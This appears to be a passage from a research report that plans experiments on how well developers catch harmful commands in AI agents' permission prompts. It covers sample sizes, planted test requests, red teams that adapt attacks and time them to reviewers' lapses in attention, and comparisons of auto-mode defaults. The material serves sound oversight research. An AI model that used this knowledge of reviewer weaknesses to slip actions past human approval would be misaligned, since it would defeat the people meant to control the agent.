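Giving each reviewer more commands eventually makes little difference. At a correlation of 0.2, distinguishing 17% from 14% would take about 460 reviewers per group even if each answered an unlimited number of commands. The 0.2 is an assumption, so researchers would need to estimate the correlation in a pilot study.

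Distinguishing 17% from 10% is a realistic goal for the factorial experiment. Each of the three main comparisons would set one half of all the developers against the other half, so the experiment would need 300 developers, or 304 for equal numbers in each of the eight combinations.

With the same 304 developers, the experiment could detect a smaller average decline during the session, of about five percentage points, because it would compare each person's late answers with their own early ones. It would probably detect a steeper decline in one condition than another only if the difference was about ten points or more. These figures also assume that developers miss most of the harmful commands, as Anthropic's testers did. If they caught around 60%, as Yan's participants did, the experiment would need about twice as many people to detect differences of the same size.

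Recruiting enough developers could be difficult, though a recruitment service that checks people's jobs may help. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of the 583 submissions to their survey of developers. Most of the rejected submissions came from people who finished implausibly fast, and five came from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models. At that rate, researchers would need about 870 applicants to get 304 usable developers. They would need only about 350 if they did as well as Wu and colleagues did with Prolific, a service that had checked people's jobs, where 79 of 91 submissions were kept.

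### What would count for or against transfer

Researchers should decide before the experiment which results would count as a failure to transfer. A statistically nonsignificant result is not enough to show this, because a small experiment can miss a real effect. They might, for example, decide that a difference of less than five percentage points in hit rate is too small to matter in practice.

| Earlier finding | Supports transfer to permission prompts | Counts against it |
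|---|---|---|
| Detection declines with time | Hits fall between the halves, and the 95% interval excludes zero | The whole interval is below a five-point fall |
| Sensitivity declines with time | d′ falls, and false alarms stay level or rise | d′ stays level while c rises |
| Rarity makes people stricter | Fewer hits and false alarms at 2% than at 20%, with d′ similar | Hits differ by less than five points |
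| Control over pace protects performance | Hits decline less among self-paced developers | The declines differ by less than five points |

Any other result would leave the question open. If hits did not decline at all, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point fall with 304 developers. It would need nearly 600 developers to have the same chance of ruling out an effect of rarity, and about 1,200 to have that chance of ruling out a benefit from self-pacing.

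If developers who saw only the commands caught fewer harmful ones over time, but those who also saw the commands' effects did not, the clock-watching experiments would be a better guide to oversight with command-only prompts than with more informative ones. If both groups missed most harmful commands from the start, teaching people what to look for would matter more than preventing a decline.

None of these results would automatically apply to code review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. People may be more careful in some forms of oversight than in others, so each form needs its own test.

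### Planting test items in real work

An experiment cannot fully reproduce the consequences of a real mistake. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues make this criticism of most vigilance research, whose participants know they cannot miss a real cancer or let a real weapon onto an aircraft. A field study could instead add harmless imitations of dangerous requests to developers' ordinary work, as airports add images of weapons to baggage scans.

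Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day and 2% of them are planted. Seeing 100 planted items, roughly the number that airport screeners need for scores reliable enough to compare groups, would take

100 / (100 × 0.02) = 50 working days

or about ten weeks. If automatic approval cut the number of prompts to a ninth, it would take 450 working days. A study of developers who see few prompts would therefore have to combine results from many people instead of scoring each person.

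Combining results also makes it possible to detect smaller changes. Each developer would see 20 planted items in the first ten working days and another 20 in the last ten. With a correlation of 0.2 between a developer's answers, about 92 developers would be enough to detect a fall from 17% to 14%, provided everyone declined by a similar amount. If some declined much more than others, the study would need more developers.

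**Consent.** Developers should be told that they may see artificial requests over the coming months, but not when. Employees may find it hard to refuse a study that their employer supports, so an independent ethics board should review it, and managers should not see individual scores. Yan had no access to such a board, but that mattered less in an 11-minute simulation than it would in a study of people at their jobs. Keeping scores private would also make the results more accurate, because developers who feared for their jobs might be unusually careful.

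Anthropic planted test requests by replacing the text of real prompts, which was safe in a test environment. In real work, a developer who approved such a prompt would let through a command they had never seen. A planted request should therefore be an extra prompt that runs nothing if approved, and the software should hold the agent's real request until the developer has responded to the test. If the developer rejects the planted request or raises an alarm, the software should immediately reveal the test, before anyone starts investigating a fake emergency.

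Planting test requests could also lead developers to assume an alarming request is only a test and approve it. The company should keep its existing automatic protections on, and developers should know that approving a real request always has real effects.

**Realism.** A planted request should fit the task and resemble mistakes that agents have made. After the study, researchers could show developers a mix of real and planted requests and ask which were planted. If developers can tell them apart, their hit rate probably overstates how well they would catch a real mistake. Buser and colleagues also recommend replacing planted images that almost everyone catches, since these reveal little about who is better at the job.

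Researchers should also plant harmless requests to measure false alarms. Buser and colleagues note that some airport software can similarly add complete images of harmless bags. Harmless requests would also show whether developers rejected planted requests because they looked dangerous or because they looked fake.

For safety, the software must tell developers immediately when they have rejected a test, but this also shows them how common tests are. It could report missed tests either at once or only when the study ends. Randomly assigning developers to these two versions would show how much the feedback changes their behaviour.

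### When planting changes what it measures

If one real request in 1,000 is harmful and 2% of prompts are planted, developers see about 21 times as many apparently harmful requests as before. That alone could make them more alert. In the experiments in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted targets raised prevalence from 4% to 44%, and participants knew why the targets had been planted. In the first experiment, people spent an average of 22.8 seconds before deciding there was no target, compared with 13.5 seconds without planting. They also became more willing to report targets.

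To measure whether planted prompts change how closely developers read, researchers could make them 2% of the prompts some developers see, 0.2% for others and none for the rest. The group with no planted prompts would have no hit rate, but its reading times would show how long people spend on ordinary prompts when nobody is testing them. If the other groups spend just as long on ordinary prompts, planting has probably not changed their attention much. If people read longer and catch more at 2% than at 0.2%, the hit rate at 2% overstates ordinary performance.

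The first planted item each developer sees is also useful, because no earlier test has changed their expectations. A hit rate that rises sharply after the first item would suggest the study was training people. Such training may not last. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites research in which the effects of a burst of frequent targets wore off within a few dozen trials.

The field study would support the direction of the laboratory findings if the hit rate fell over the weeks while the planted items stayed equally difficult. It would count against them if the 95% interval ruled out a fall of more than, say, three percentage points. A partial recovery after weekends would suggest habituation or fatigue, while a lasting fall in both hits and false alarms would fit better with people having learned that problems are rare.

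Testing whether the size transfers requires a prediction made in advance. Suppose that developers in the factorial experiment catch 20% of harmful requests when they see only commands and 40% when they also see the effects. If 70% of planted requests in the field study show only commands, the predicted hit rate is

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 40% = 26%

A field result of 24%, with a 95% interval from 21% to 27%, would support using laboratory figures to plan real oversight. A result of 40%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 44%, would count against doing so, even if hits still declined over time. The researchers would then have to look for an important difference between the laboratory and the workplace that their calculation omitted.

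### Independent attacks

Planted items do not adapt to reviewers as an adversary would. An independent red team, a group hired to imitate attackers, could adapt its attacks in a copy of the workplace with no access to real data or systems. The team should not see the planted items and should have several rounds to learn from failed attempts.

Apollo Research's tests of Anthropic's classifier offer a partial model. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Testing on a separate set of attacks revealed both changes. Trained human reviewers need the same kind of test, because they may have learned to recognise only the examples used in training.

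In another of Anthropic's evaluations, all 720 attacks against its latest models in auto mode failed, but these were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If all the attempts were independent, the result would rule out a success rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence. If repeated attempts at the same scenario always had the same outcome, it would rule out only rates above about 4%. The attackers had also optimised their methods against an older model that was not in the comparison. A test of human reviewers should therefore use many different attacks and let the red team adapt its methods to those reviewers.

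Researchers could then compare each reviewer's hit rate on planted items with their hit rate on attacks. Chance errors in both scores make the observed correlation weaker than the true one:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of planted score × reliability of attack score)

Suppose the true correlation between reviewers' scores on planted items and their scores on attacks is 0.6, but the reliability of the scores is 0.7 for planted items and only 0.3 for a short series of attacks. The observed correlation would be about 0.27, and researchers would need roughly 100 reviewers for an 80% chance of detecting it. If a smaller study found no relationship, that would be only weak evidence that planted items are not a valid test.

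If reviewers who catch more planted items also catch more attacks, a company can use planted items to compare people or interfaces. If a study large enough to detect a useful correlation finds none, planted items measure something other than attack detection. As with the airport scores, a good result on planted items would still not show how many real attacks people catch.

The red team could also test whether attackers can exploit a decline in attention. The team would choose when to submit half of its attacks and would submit the rest at random times. More successes at the chosen times would show that reviewers have predictable periods of weakness. If choosing the time didn't help, even after the team had watched the reviewers for several weeks, there would be less reason to worry that attackers could exploit a decline during the day.

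### Learning from changes in default settings

Companies sometimes change how much people review at different times for different customers, which creates a natural experiment. When Anthropic made auto mode the default on some Claude Code plans in August 2026, it left the mode optional at first for business customers on its Enterprise plan and for those using its API. Researchers with access to the records could compare the two groups before and after the switch:

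effect = (change in the group that switched) − (change in the group that did not)

Suppose serious unrequested harm fell from 20 to 12 sessions per 100,000 on the plans that switched, and from 18 to 16 on the others. The estimated effect of switching would be a reduction of 6 per 100,000, which is the drop of 8 on the plans that switched minus the drop of 2 on the others. The subtraction accounts for anything that affected everyone, such as a better model.

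This comparison should include everyone on each plan, whichever mode they used, because people who choose manual approval may differ from those who accept the default. If the new default changed the mode in only 60% of sessions, an overall reduction of 6 harmful sessions per 100,000 would mean a reduction of 10 per 100,000 (6/0.6) among the sessions whose mode changed.

The estimate assumes that harm would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the switch. Harm may already have been changing at different rates for large companies and individual subscribers, so researchers should check the trends over several earlier months. They should count harm per piece of finished work as well as per session, because a session that accomplishes more has more opportunities to go wrong. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests.

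Because serious harm is rare, such a study would need many sessions. Detecting a drop from 2 harmful sessions per 10,000 to 1 per 10,000 would take about 235,000 sessions in each group, and more if the same users appeared repeatedly. Researchers would have to examine a random sample of sessions, not only those a safety system flagged.

If harm fell after the switch, that would support using the classifier but would not show why people had missed harmful actions. To find out why, researchers could plant test items among the prompts that people still receive. If reviewers caught a larger share of these items after the number of prompts fell, that would support the finding that people miss more when volume is high or targets are rare. If their hit rate stayed within a few percentage points of its earlier level despite far fewer prompts, that would count against applying the finding to this kind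 of oversight. A change of default often alters volume and prevalence together, so only an experiment like the factorial one could separate their effects.

A company could get stronger evidence by introducing a change to different teams in random order, as the Dutch hospitals did with drug alerts. It could, for example, test Mitchell and colleagues' recommendation to rotate people between tasks to prevent fatigue. If teams caught more planted items soon after rotation began, whether they started early or late, that would support treating oversight of agents as a problem of sustained attention. If rotation made no useful difference but showing reviewers the effects of commands did, their main problem would be understanding what they were approving.
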